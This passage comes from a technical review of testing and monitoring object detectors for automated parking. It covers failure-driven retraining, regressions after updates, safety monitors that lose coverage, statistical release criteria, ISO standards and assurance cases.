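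With BAL, the detector reached an mAP of 62 per cent on the street video using 40 per cent fewer labels than with random or low-confidence selection. By the fifth round, BAL was 1.5 points ahead of both methods. It did not overtake a simpler method, which picks evenly among the flagged frames, until the last round, so much of the benefit probably came from using the rules at all.

Kang and colleagues also retrained detectors without new human labels. When a car briefly disappeared from the detections, a program filled in the missing box from neighbouring frames. They trained the video detector on 750 frames with such gaps and 250 random ones, and its mAP rose from 34.4 to 49.9. For nuScenes, they took the missing boxes from a lidar detector, and the camera detector's mAP rose from 10.6 to 14.1.

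The detectors had been trained on ordinary photographs, not on these recordings. Some of the gain may therefore come from adapting to the camera, which almost any training on its images might have achieved. The detector, SSD, was also old and weak. A modern detector already trained on images from the camera has less room to improve.

### Failure-driven data collection with newer detectors

In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generate new training videos from the current failures of StreamPETR, a detector that works on camera images. In each round, they find the 75 nuScenes validation scenes in which the detector does worst and note up to four weak classes in each. For each scene, they look up 16 training clips with similar layout and motion. An AI agent based on GPT-6 then adds objects or changes the weather in these clips, and a video generator turns the result into labelled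 training data.

| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| real only | 0 | 39.82 | 48.56 |
| real, plus regenerated versions of all training scenes | 0.94 | 41.89 | 51.61 |
| real, plus one round of targeted scenes | 0.17 | 44.17 | 53.98 |
| real, plus three rounds of targeted scenes | 0.48 | 45.98 | 55.74 |

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, one round of targeted scenes raised mAP about twice as much as regenerating the whole dataset, with less than a fifth as many synthetic frames. They kept the validation scenes out of the training data but used them both to choose the targets and to compute the final score. Because the new data targeted the same weaknesses that the score measured, the gain may be smaller on other drives. A team should choose its targets on one set of drives and measure the result on another.

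The regenerated scenes also contain no added objects, so targeting is not the only difference between them and the targeted scenes. When Yao and colleagues tried random targets, they compared how often the agent added objects, not the accuracy of the resulting detector.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) has a better control, though for a robot's indoor navigation. Collecting 40,000 additional samples in places like those where the robot had failed, such as near blank walls and thin objects, reduced the failure rate from 46 to 18 per cent. Collecting the same number evenly across the building reduced it only to 34 per cent. This comparison favours the targeted data if the test runs came mostly from the difficult places.

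The advantage is smaller when a team must choose among unlabelled images without knowing where the errors are. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, trained a second model to predict a detector's errors from its internal features and outputs. They selected images by the predicted errors, weighting each type of error by its effect on average precision. The table shows the average mAP of the detector, a small YOLOv8, as the labelled share of the images grew from 5 to 25 per cent.

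| Dataset and run | Chosen by predicted errors | Chosen at random | Chosen for rare internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, run 1 | 13.93 | 13.31 | 12.88 |
| BDD100K, run 2 | 13.25 | 13.18 | 12.13 |
| COCO, run 1 | 15.84 | 15.96 | 15.23 |
| COCO, run 2 | 15.74 | 15.54 | 14.85 |

Choosing images by predicted errors beat random selection in three of the four runs, but the margin was clear in only two. The method also used 1,500 extra labelled images to learn to predict errors. With random selection, those images could have been used for training instead, and they are almost half as many as one BDD100K round adds.

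The last column suggests caution in using internal monitors to collect data. Images with rare internal features were worse training data than random images in all four runs. In a separate comparison on BDD100K, they caused about 4 per cent more errors than images chosen by predicted errors, but training on them produced a less accurate detector. An image can cause many errors and still teach the detector little, for example because it is blurred. Nakaya and colleagues' method, like other monitors that use the features of each detection, does not directly cover objects the detector misses.

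Using uncertainty to choose what to label has a different drawback. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025), which selects individual objects for labelling, found that uncertainty-based methods are biased towards distant ones, whose labels do little to help a parking car. By selecting for variety instead, it reached 95 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of full labelling on Waymo's public dataset with 75 per cent fewer labels.

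The evidence therefore favours collecting data for a confirmed weakness over collecting whatever a monitor flags. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for driving models that plan a path. It measures the failure rate for each condition and level of difficulty, generates most of its new scenes for the cases where the model still fails, and measures again after each round. It also pairs scenes in which a hidden pedestrian emerges with control scenes. A team repairing the parking detector could add scenes with the same parked van but no pedestrian, to check that the detector has not learned to report a person beside every van.

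### When a repair creates new errors

Flawed new training data can introduce new errors into a detector. When Yao and colleagues had their agent plan all its edits before seeing any results, 117 of 1,248 attempts to insert an object left the image unchanged but passed as successful. Each would have added a label for an object that is not in the image, which trains the detector to report nonexistent objects. In the actual system, the agent sees the result of each edit and can try again.

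Even correct data can move errors from one group of images to another. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, study negative flips, the cases that a model got right before an update and gets wrong afterwards. They trained an image classifier on half of ImageNet's classes, then trained a larger one on all of them. On the original classes, the error rate fell from 25.55 to 22.32 per cent. Yet the new model got 6.14 per cent of the images wrong that the old one had got right. The average hides this because

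change in error rate = share newly wrong − share newly right

and about 9.4 per cent of the images became right. Training the new model to imitate the old one where the old one was correct, along with an adjustment that protects the original classes, cut the newly wrong share to between 3.5 and 3.8 per cent. These are classifiers, and a detector may behave differently, but adding an animal class to the parking detector is a similar kind of change.

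A team can list the pedestrians that the retrained model newly gets wrong and sort them by slice. If 20 children changed between detected and missed, and 16 of them are newly missed, chance is an unlikely explanation, because with equal odds in both directions 16 or more would be newly missed about 0.6 per cent of the time. Retraining on the old data with a different random seed also changes some results, so one such run gives the team a baseline.

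An ordinary test set can miss abilities that a detector loses during retraining. Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Losing the name before the box*, retrained four detectors on specialised datasets of 247 images each, none of them driving recordings. Accuracy on the new task improved, but the detectors became worse at drawing boxes around objects outside the new classes, even when any class name counted as correct. Faster R-CNN covered 95 per cent of such objects before retraining and 79 to 85 per cent afterwards. The test sets for the new tasks contained none of these objects, so scores on them could not show the decline.

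Retraining the parking detector on dogs could therefore weaken its response to a shopping trolley. Bui and colleagues recovered part of the loss by averaging the original and retrained detectors' weights in a 1:3 ratio, which lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. Changing fewer parameters does not reliably prevent the loss. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), LoRA, a form of retraining that changes few parameters, lowered most driving models' results on rare cases.

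### When the detector learns to satisfy the monitor

Retraining a detector can also remove a monitor's alarms without removing the errors. Kang and colleagues' automatic labels replace an object's inconsistent classes with its most frequent one. If the detector calls a cyclist a pedestrian in six of ten frames, the correction makes the other four wrong too. Retraining on these labels trains the detector to call the cyclist a pedestrian in every frame, and the class rule then raises no alarm.

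BAL carries less of this risk because people label the frames. But fewer alarms still count as progress in BAL, as they do when a team releases the version with the fewest alarms. Such a team needs labelled recordings and at least one monitor that was not used to choose the data, create the labels or select the version.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

A monitor can lose effectiveness even if nobody trains against it. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (SAFECOMP, 2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested a simulated car in CARLA. A neural network drove the car directly from sensor data, while a separate, non-learned monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and braked in an emergency.

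They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, first without the monitor. They then replayed each drive with the monitor switched on and checked whether it prevented the crash. The coverage is the share of crashes it prevents, so

crashes with monitor = crashes without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The table compares the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles.

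| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, and the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. The monitored car crashed more often with the fifth version at all four traffic levels, though only 4 per cent more often in the lightest traffic. Someone who assumed that the monitor's coverage had not changed would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate with the monitor by 39 per cent.

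These cars crashed every few kilometres, and Terrosi and colleagues trained the network only once, so the experiment cannot show how common the effect is in mature systems. The experiment also let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so its false alarms could not cause accidents. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and it is enough for that. The network combined perception and control, but the same reasoning applies to a detector and its monitor.

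Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, found a similar shift with a simulated robot arm that places a cube in a tray. The monitor was a vision-language model that classified each attempt as a success or failure from a camera image. In one type of failure, the arm kept holding the cube above the tray's floor. Training reduced these failures from 15.9 to 1.8 per cent of attempts, but the share of them that the monitor mistook for successes rose from 31 to 50 per cent. In more of the remaining failures, the cube was below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube. The training used the simulator's ground truth, not the monitor's output, so the arm had not learned to pass the monitor's check.

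In both experiments, the share of failures that the monitor missed grew by a factor of about 1.6 after the repair. The arm failed only a ninth as often, so its undetected failures still dropped from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of attempts. The car's crashes fell by only a quarter, so its undetected crashes increased. A team therefore has to compare the number of undetected errors per drive before and after a repair, as well as the monitor's detection rate.

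Changes to the vehicle can invalidate a monitor too. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examines a safety shield, software that overrides a controller's dangerous actions. When the shield still used the old values for braking force and mass, collisions occurred, mostly when the brakes were weak and the vehicle was heavy. Updating the values eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak.

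### What to rerun after retraining

Retraining can change every weight in the detector, so earlier results do not carry over to the new version. The team has to repeat these tests:

1. Test the repaired weakness on new drives that had no part in the training, including similar scenes without the object.
2. Run the full labelled test set, compare every slice with the previous version, and inspect the newly wrong cases.
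3. Test objects outside the detector's classes, such as trolleys and fallen boxes, to see whether the detector or another part of the system still responds to them.
4. Rebuild the monitors that read the detector's internal values. Then measure every monitor's detection and false alarm rates on the new detector's errors, and set the thresholds again.
5. Rerun all simulated scenes that failed before, then start a new search, because the old one looked for the old detector's weaknesses.
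6. Inject the stored list of hardware faults again.
7. For a system with a runtime monitor, run the whole vehicle with and without it, and count both collisions and needless stops.

After a repair, consistency rules that refer only to boxes and classes need rewriting only if the classes change, and corrected labels remain valid. A check that compares new images with the training images needs a new baseline if the repair added training data.

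Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the learned component and its monitor together after every change, and acknowledge that this is far more work than assessing each separately. A team can reduce this work by combining several repairs in one retraining. But if new errors appear, it may have to retrain repeatedly, leaving out a different repair each time, to find the one responsible.

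## Using the results in test management and the release decision

Repeating every test after every retraining is too slow for a team that trains a new version each week. The test plan therefore has to specify which monitors run on every version, which run only before a milestone, who reviews the alarms, and which findings stop a release.

### A test plan for the monitors

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that the right measures depend on how mature a system is and how much of it is under test. Measures such as robustness to changed surroundings suit a learned component, while the outcome of a mission suits a whole system. The example plan below, which is invented, applies the same idea to the parking system.

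| When | What runs | Who reviews the results | What stops the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| every new version | consistency rules on stored recordings, the labelled test set by slice, all scenes that failed before | perception engineers | a new hazardous miss |
| before a milestone | comparison with a depth map on new drives, rebuilt internal monitors, a new simulator search, stored hardware faults | perception engineers and a safety engineer | a severe alarm that nobody has reviewed, or a confirmed hazardous error with neither a repair nor an ODD limit |
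| before release | labelled encounters that nobody has used before, whole-car runs with and without the runtime monitor | people outside the development team | a failure rate above the limit, or too few tests in a condition that the ODD includes |

Many alarms are false, so an alarm should not block a release by itself. An unreviewed severe alarm should block it, however, because otherwise a team short of time could pass a version by skipping the review. Someone also needs to recheck a random sample of the dismissed alarms to estimate how many were real. If engineers dismiss 300 alarms and a colleague finds three real errors in a sample of 50, about 18 of the 300 were probably real.

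The team has to set its limits before it sees the results. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) derive a component's limit from the limit for the whole system. They list hazards, draw a fault tree that links component failures to each hazard, and divide the tolerable risk among the components. The tolerable risk comes from a principle such as "at least as safe as comparable existing systems", which French law applies to railways.

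In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) sets three requirements for an example stop-sign detector. The detector must find a sign on the vehicle's path in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report no false sign in more than 99 per cent of frames. At ten frames per second, a detector close to the last limit could report a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, so a release criterion also needs a limit per event. Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single mAP of at least 0.90 and notes that the team has to justify this threshold. Keeping the separate limits as release criteria is safer, because mAP reflects position errors and runs of misses only weakly.

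### One record from requirement to retest

Each result needs a record linking it to everything it depends on. In a hypothetical example, the detector misses a pedestrian on an exit ramp.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | UC-AVP-01, with D_safety = 3.7 m and E_detect = 0.5 m |
| Scenario | exit ramp at dusk, wet concrete, pedestrian steps out from behind a pillar; drive 212, frames 1,840 to 1,852 |
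| Model and data | detector 4.2, training data 17, label set 9 |
| Monitor | depth-map comparison 2.3, threshold 0.4 |
| Monitor result | alarm in 9 of 13 frames |
| Verdict | fail: by the labels, the detector missed her in 11 frames, including all 9 with an alarm |
| Defect | D-88, detector, hazardous miss; probable cause: reflected headlights |
| Repair | 1,200 new ramp images; detector 4.3, training data 18 |
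| Retest | original frames pass; 2 of 60 new encounters on other ramps fail |
| Decision | D-88 stays open; no service on open ramps at dusk in this release |

Without the new encounters, the team would have closed the defect, because the repaired detector passes on the original frames. Two failures in 60 encounters are weak evidence of an improvement. If detector 4.2 failed in 6 per cent of such encounters and the repair changed nothing, a test of 60 would still produce two or fewer failures about 29 per cent of the time.

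The version numbers let the team find the verdicts affected by a later change. If someone finds a bug in version 2.3 of the depth-map comparison, the team can list every verdict that relied on it. If annotators correct label set 9, the team can recalculate the affected verdicts. Ellis and colleagues recommend tools that automate this tracing, which would otherwise take a lot of work. The records also have to include passes and dismissed alarms, since a list of defects alone cannot show how many tests the detector passed.

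### What a number of passed tests can support

Suppose the detector fails in each encounter with probability p, and no outcome affects another. The probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives, for small p,

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A team that observes no failure in n independent encounters can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If failures occur during the test, the team needs more encounters to support the same bound.

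| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 78,000 |

The team has to set the number of encounters in advance. If it extends the test after each failure until the results look good, the confidence level is no longer valid.

A detector also has to be much better than the bound to pass reliably. If its true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, a third of the bound, it would get through 30,000 encounters without a failure only 37 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 285,000.

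Stricter targets quickly become impractical to demonstrate. In the earlier example of a risk budget for parking, the detector was allowed to produce a harmful sequence of errors in at most one of 100,000 encounters. Demonstrating this takes 300,000 encounters. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car in one of every hundred manoeuvres, collecting that many encounters takes 30 million manoeuvres.

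The same formula produces the very large distances cited in debates about self-driving cars. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) adds a safety factor of 2 and requires 844 million failure-free miles for a failure rate half that of human drivers. *Certified Control* (2021) cites 275 million miles for matching the human fatality rate and notes that any change to the code invalidates the evidence.

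Prior knowledge can reduce the test distance required. In one example, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) reduces it from 275 million miles to 69 million with conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with the most pessimistic prior that fits what the assessors already believe. Those beliefs also need support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible to support a claim about a learned component with data from earlier versions, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed.

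### Which tests count

Frames from one drive are not independent tests. Ten seconds of video at ten frames per second show the same pedestrian, in the same coat and light, 100 times. If the outcomes of any two of these frames have a correlation of ρ, m frames are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. A test with 30,000 frames from 300 such encounters then supports a bound of about 0.5 per cent, not 0.01 per cent. It is simpler to count each encounter once, as a failure if the detector violates the requirement at any point. Encounters on the same drive still share the weather and the camera, so the team should spread them over many drives and days.

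Scenes from a search for failures cannot be used to estimate or bound the failure rate in use. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many errors as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often errors will occur in use. If a search generates 5,000 scenes and none fail, an upper bound of 3/5,000 on the failure rate is still unfounded, because the search selected scenes based on earlier results and ignored how often such scenes occur in a real car park. Randomly drawn simulated scenes avoid this problem, but they support claims about real driving only to the extent that the simulator is valid.

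The team also cannot claim the bound for zero failures by repairing a failure and rerunning the same 30,000 encounters, because those encounters influenced the new version. It can still use them to check that old errors do not return, but it needs new encounters to claim the bound.

Monitors can nevertheless help choose tests for an assessment, provided the team knows how likely it was to pick each one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, cite a sampling method that finds many errors and still gives an unbiased estimate. Suppose a monitor flags 5,000 of 100,000 unlabelled encounters, and the team labels 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones, chosen at random within each group. It finds errors in 100 of the flagged encounters (20 per cent) and in 5 of the others (1 per cent). The estimated error rate is

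0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

Without the weights, the result would be 10.5 per cent. Labelling 1,000 encounters completely at random would give a similarly precise estimate, but only about 20 errors to study instead of 105.

### Weighting local robustness by expected use

Zhao and colleagues also propose a reliability assessment model that tests many small variations of each known input. The quantity it estimates is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input in actual use. This depends on the operational profile, a probability distribution that describes how often each kind of input occurs. The method has four steps:

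1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell should be smaller than the distance between the closest known examples of different classes, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. Estimate from data how often inputs will fall into each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and measure the share the network gets wrong.
4. Add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

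where Opᵢ is the expected share of inputs in cell i and λᵢ is the error rate there. The conditions in the parking example are far larger than these cells, but they show the effect of the weights.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark coat at night | 4% | 1% | 0.040% |
| exit ramp at dusk | 0.5% | 6% | 0.030% |
| everything else | 95.5% | 0.02% | 0.019% |
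| total | 100% | | 0.089% |

In a car park where exit ramps at dusk make up 5 per cent of encounters and "everything else" makes up correspondingly less, the total would be 0.36 per cent, so the same detector would fail four times as often there.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points in a square and two standard image collections.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate weighted by expected use |
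|---|---|---|---|
| points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the main example, weighting raises the estimate because many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where most errors occur. For the sparse points, however, the estimate is only a tenth of the error on the test set. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to the networks' robustness. But if the test points reflect actual use, the test error measures the same quantity directly, so the two figures should be close.

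The way the method handles empty cells may explain part of the gap. When a cell contains no labelled example, the method takes the network's majority answer as correct, so it counts the cell as error-free even if the network is always wrong there. The gap is largest where the data are sparse and smallest where they are dense, which fits this explanation.

The confidence bounds also look too tight. The published upper bound for the main example is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate. The calculation appears to use the variance where the formula requires the standard deviation. Unless the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations, the bound should be about 0.88 per cent.

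Zhao and colleagues also assume that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they call hard to justify in practice. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so for images they tested only the most frequently used cells of a compressed representation. Even so, the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are far smaller than a car's camera images, took 6.7 seconds each, or about 43 hours if run one after another. Because the method applies to classifiers, a team would need another definition of error for a detector that misses a pedestrian altogether. For now, a team can more easily apply the weighting to a few well-tested slices than to millions of cells.

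A change of location can affect the failure rates as well as the weights. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate ranges for the perception component's error rates and calculate the probability that the whole system is safe if the true rates lie in those ranges. They then use data from the new environment to estimate a second probability, that the true rates do lie in those ranges. Suppose a safety result holds for miss rates between 1 and 3 per cent. If the detector misses 4 of 200 independent test pedestrians in a new car park, and the team starts with no preference for any rate, the probability that the true rate is in this range is about 67 per cent. With 10 misses it is about 4 per cent. Peper and colleagues tested their method on a synthetic example and a simple simulated car on a hill,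 not on road traffic.

### What the standards ask

In documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An annex labelled "informative" contains no requirements.

The most specific document for this subject is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project. ISO has marked it for revision. Work on a full International Standard entered ISO's official programme on 7 October 2026 with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. According to *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle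 AI safety*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, work on a technical report on that subject started on 2 June 2026.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards caused by a function's insufficient specification or performance rather than by a breakdown. A detector that misses pedestrians in dark coats is a typical case. A revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO.

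ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, covers the design, testing and operation of whole automated driving systems. ISO published it in April 2025 and marked it for revision that December.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has guidance on machine learning, which Valentin and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still described as proposed. It arranges development in a W-shaped sequence, and evidence about the learning process is a central part.

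| Document | Requirements | Recommendations and examples | Where monitoring appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | trace each safety requirement to its source; give every test case pass/fail criteria; test the component alone and in the integrated AI system | informative annexes with example measures, metrics and a sample argument | measures during operation; a few headings in an annex |
| ISO 21448 | its scope describes a general argument framework, not fixed test limits | guidance on design, verification, validation and operation; a clause on recommending release | observation during operation |
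| ISO/TS 5083 | clauses on verification, validation and operation, which combine requirements with recommendations | sections headed "Example solution"; an informative annex on AI | field monitoring during operation |
| EASA guidance | objectives for learning assurance, some still labelled "anticipated" | the document as a whole is guidance | the model's input, output and internal representation, at runtime |

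The entries for ISO/PAS 8800 follow Hawkins, who restates many of its requirements. He also lists a duty to report every safety requirement that the AI system does not fully meet or meets only for some inputs. The exit-ramp defect falls under this duty because the detector meets UC-AVP-01 only if the ODD excludes open ramps at dusk.

None of the requirements Hawkins restates calls for a monitor during development. The closest match is in a draft of the document that ISO circulated in August 2024, where an informative annex lists "Monitoring multiple scores" among the safety measures for training. In the research literature, too, "monitoring" usually refers to monitoring in operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, defines it as observing a system in production and describes it as an extension of testing.

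A team that uses monitors during development can present them as a verification method, and an assessor will expect the same pass/fail criteria and traceability as for any other test. Testing alone will not be enough in aviation. Valentin and colleagues cite DO-178C, the standard for commercial aircraft software, which states that testing cannot show the absence of errors.

### From test results to an assurance case

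An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Dong and colleagues start theirs with that claim, replace it with the claim that the system meets a set of safety requirements, and break this second claim down until test results can support each part. Each step also rests on assumptions, which need their own support.

For the parking detector, one of the lower claims might be that version 5.0 violates UC-AVP-01 in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. The evidence could be 30,000 new encounters without a failure. The assumptions are that these encounters are independent and reflect actual use, that the labels are correct, and that version 5.0 is the version in the car. Monitors can support some of these assumptions. For instance, consistency rules can uncover wrong labels, and a check for out-of-distribution images can show that the test drives differ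 from recordings made in the intended car parks.

The errors that monitors found, and their repairs, are evidence for a separate claim, that the team looked for weaknesses and dealt with each one. Even a long list of repaired defects does not show how many remain. Any figure that combines several estimates, such as the crash rate calculated from the groups of driving conditions, depends on every assumption behind those estimates.

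An absence of alarms can support a bound on the failure rate only if the team knows how many errors the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor has a detection rate of d and runs over n independent, unlabelled encounters. Engineers review all its alarms and find that every one is false. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is then about

3 / (d × n)

If a monitor with a detection rate of 45 per cent raises no alarm in 30,000 encounters, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1 in 4,500 encounters. This evidence is attractive because the encounters need no labels. But the formula assumes that the monitor would catch 45 per cent of the remaining errors. A temporal rule catches none of the pedestrians that the detector misses in every frame, so the absence of alarms gives no bound on how often such misses occur.

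### The monitor needs evidence too

A monitor is also a software tool, and it can be wrong. ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates a development tool by whether its malfunction could introduce an error or let one through, and by how likely the team is to notice. By this reasoning, the team needs little evidence that a monitor works if it only suggests frames for inspection, because the labelled tests still take place. The team needs much more evidence if it treats the absence of a warning as a pass or skips labelling because of the monitor.

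ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in software tools, including those that support safety work, but its scope excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. Many monitors in this field are learned, such as depth networks, error predictors and vision-language models that review labels. A team that relies on one therefore has to decide for itself what evidence is sufficient to justify confidence in it.

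A fixed set of recordings with deliberately inserted errors is a practical source of evidence about the monitor. Engineers take sequences in which the detector was right, then delete a pedestrian from its output for three frames, swap an object's class or move a box by a metre. Every new version of the monitor has to find these errors and accept the untouched sequences. Inserted errors are often easier to find than real ones, so the detection rate in the safety argument should be measured on the detector's own errors.

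The monitor's developers should not be the only people who assess it. They are likely to test for the errors they had in mind when they built it, and may overlook conditions they also missed in the design. Hawkins applies this principle to the stop-sign detector, where people outside the development team create the verification data. They add extreme conditions and, on experts' advice, difficult combinations such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light.

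To test a monitor, outsiders could collect real detector errors from drives the developers have never seen, and keep them secret until the monitor's threshold is final. If they measure a detection rate of 25 per cent instead of the developers' 45 per cent, the bound from the 30,000 encounters weakens from 1 in 4,500 to 1 in 2,500.
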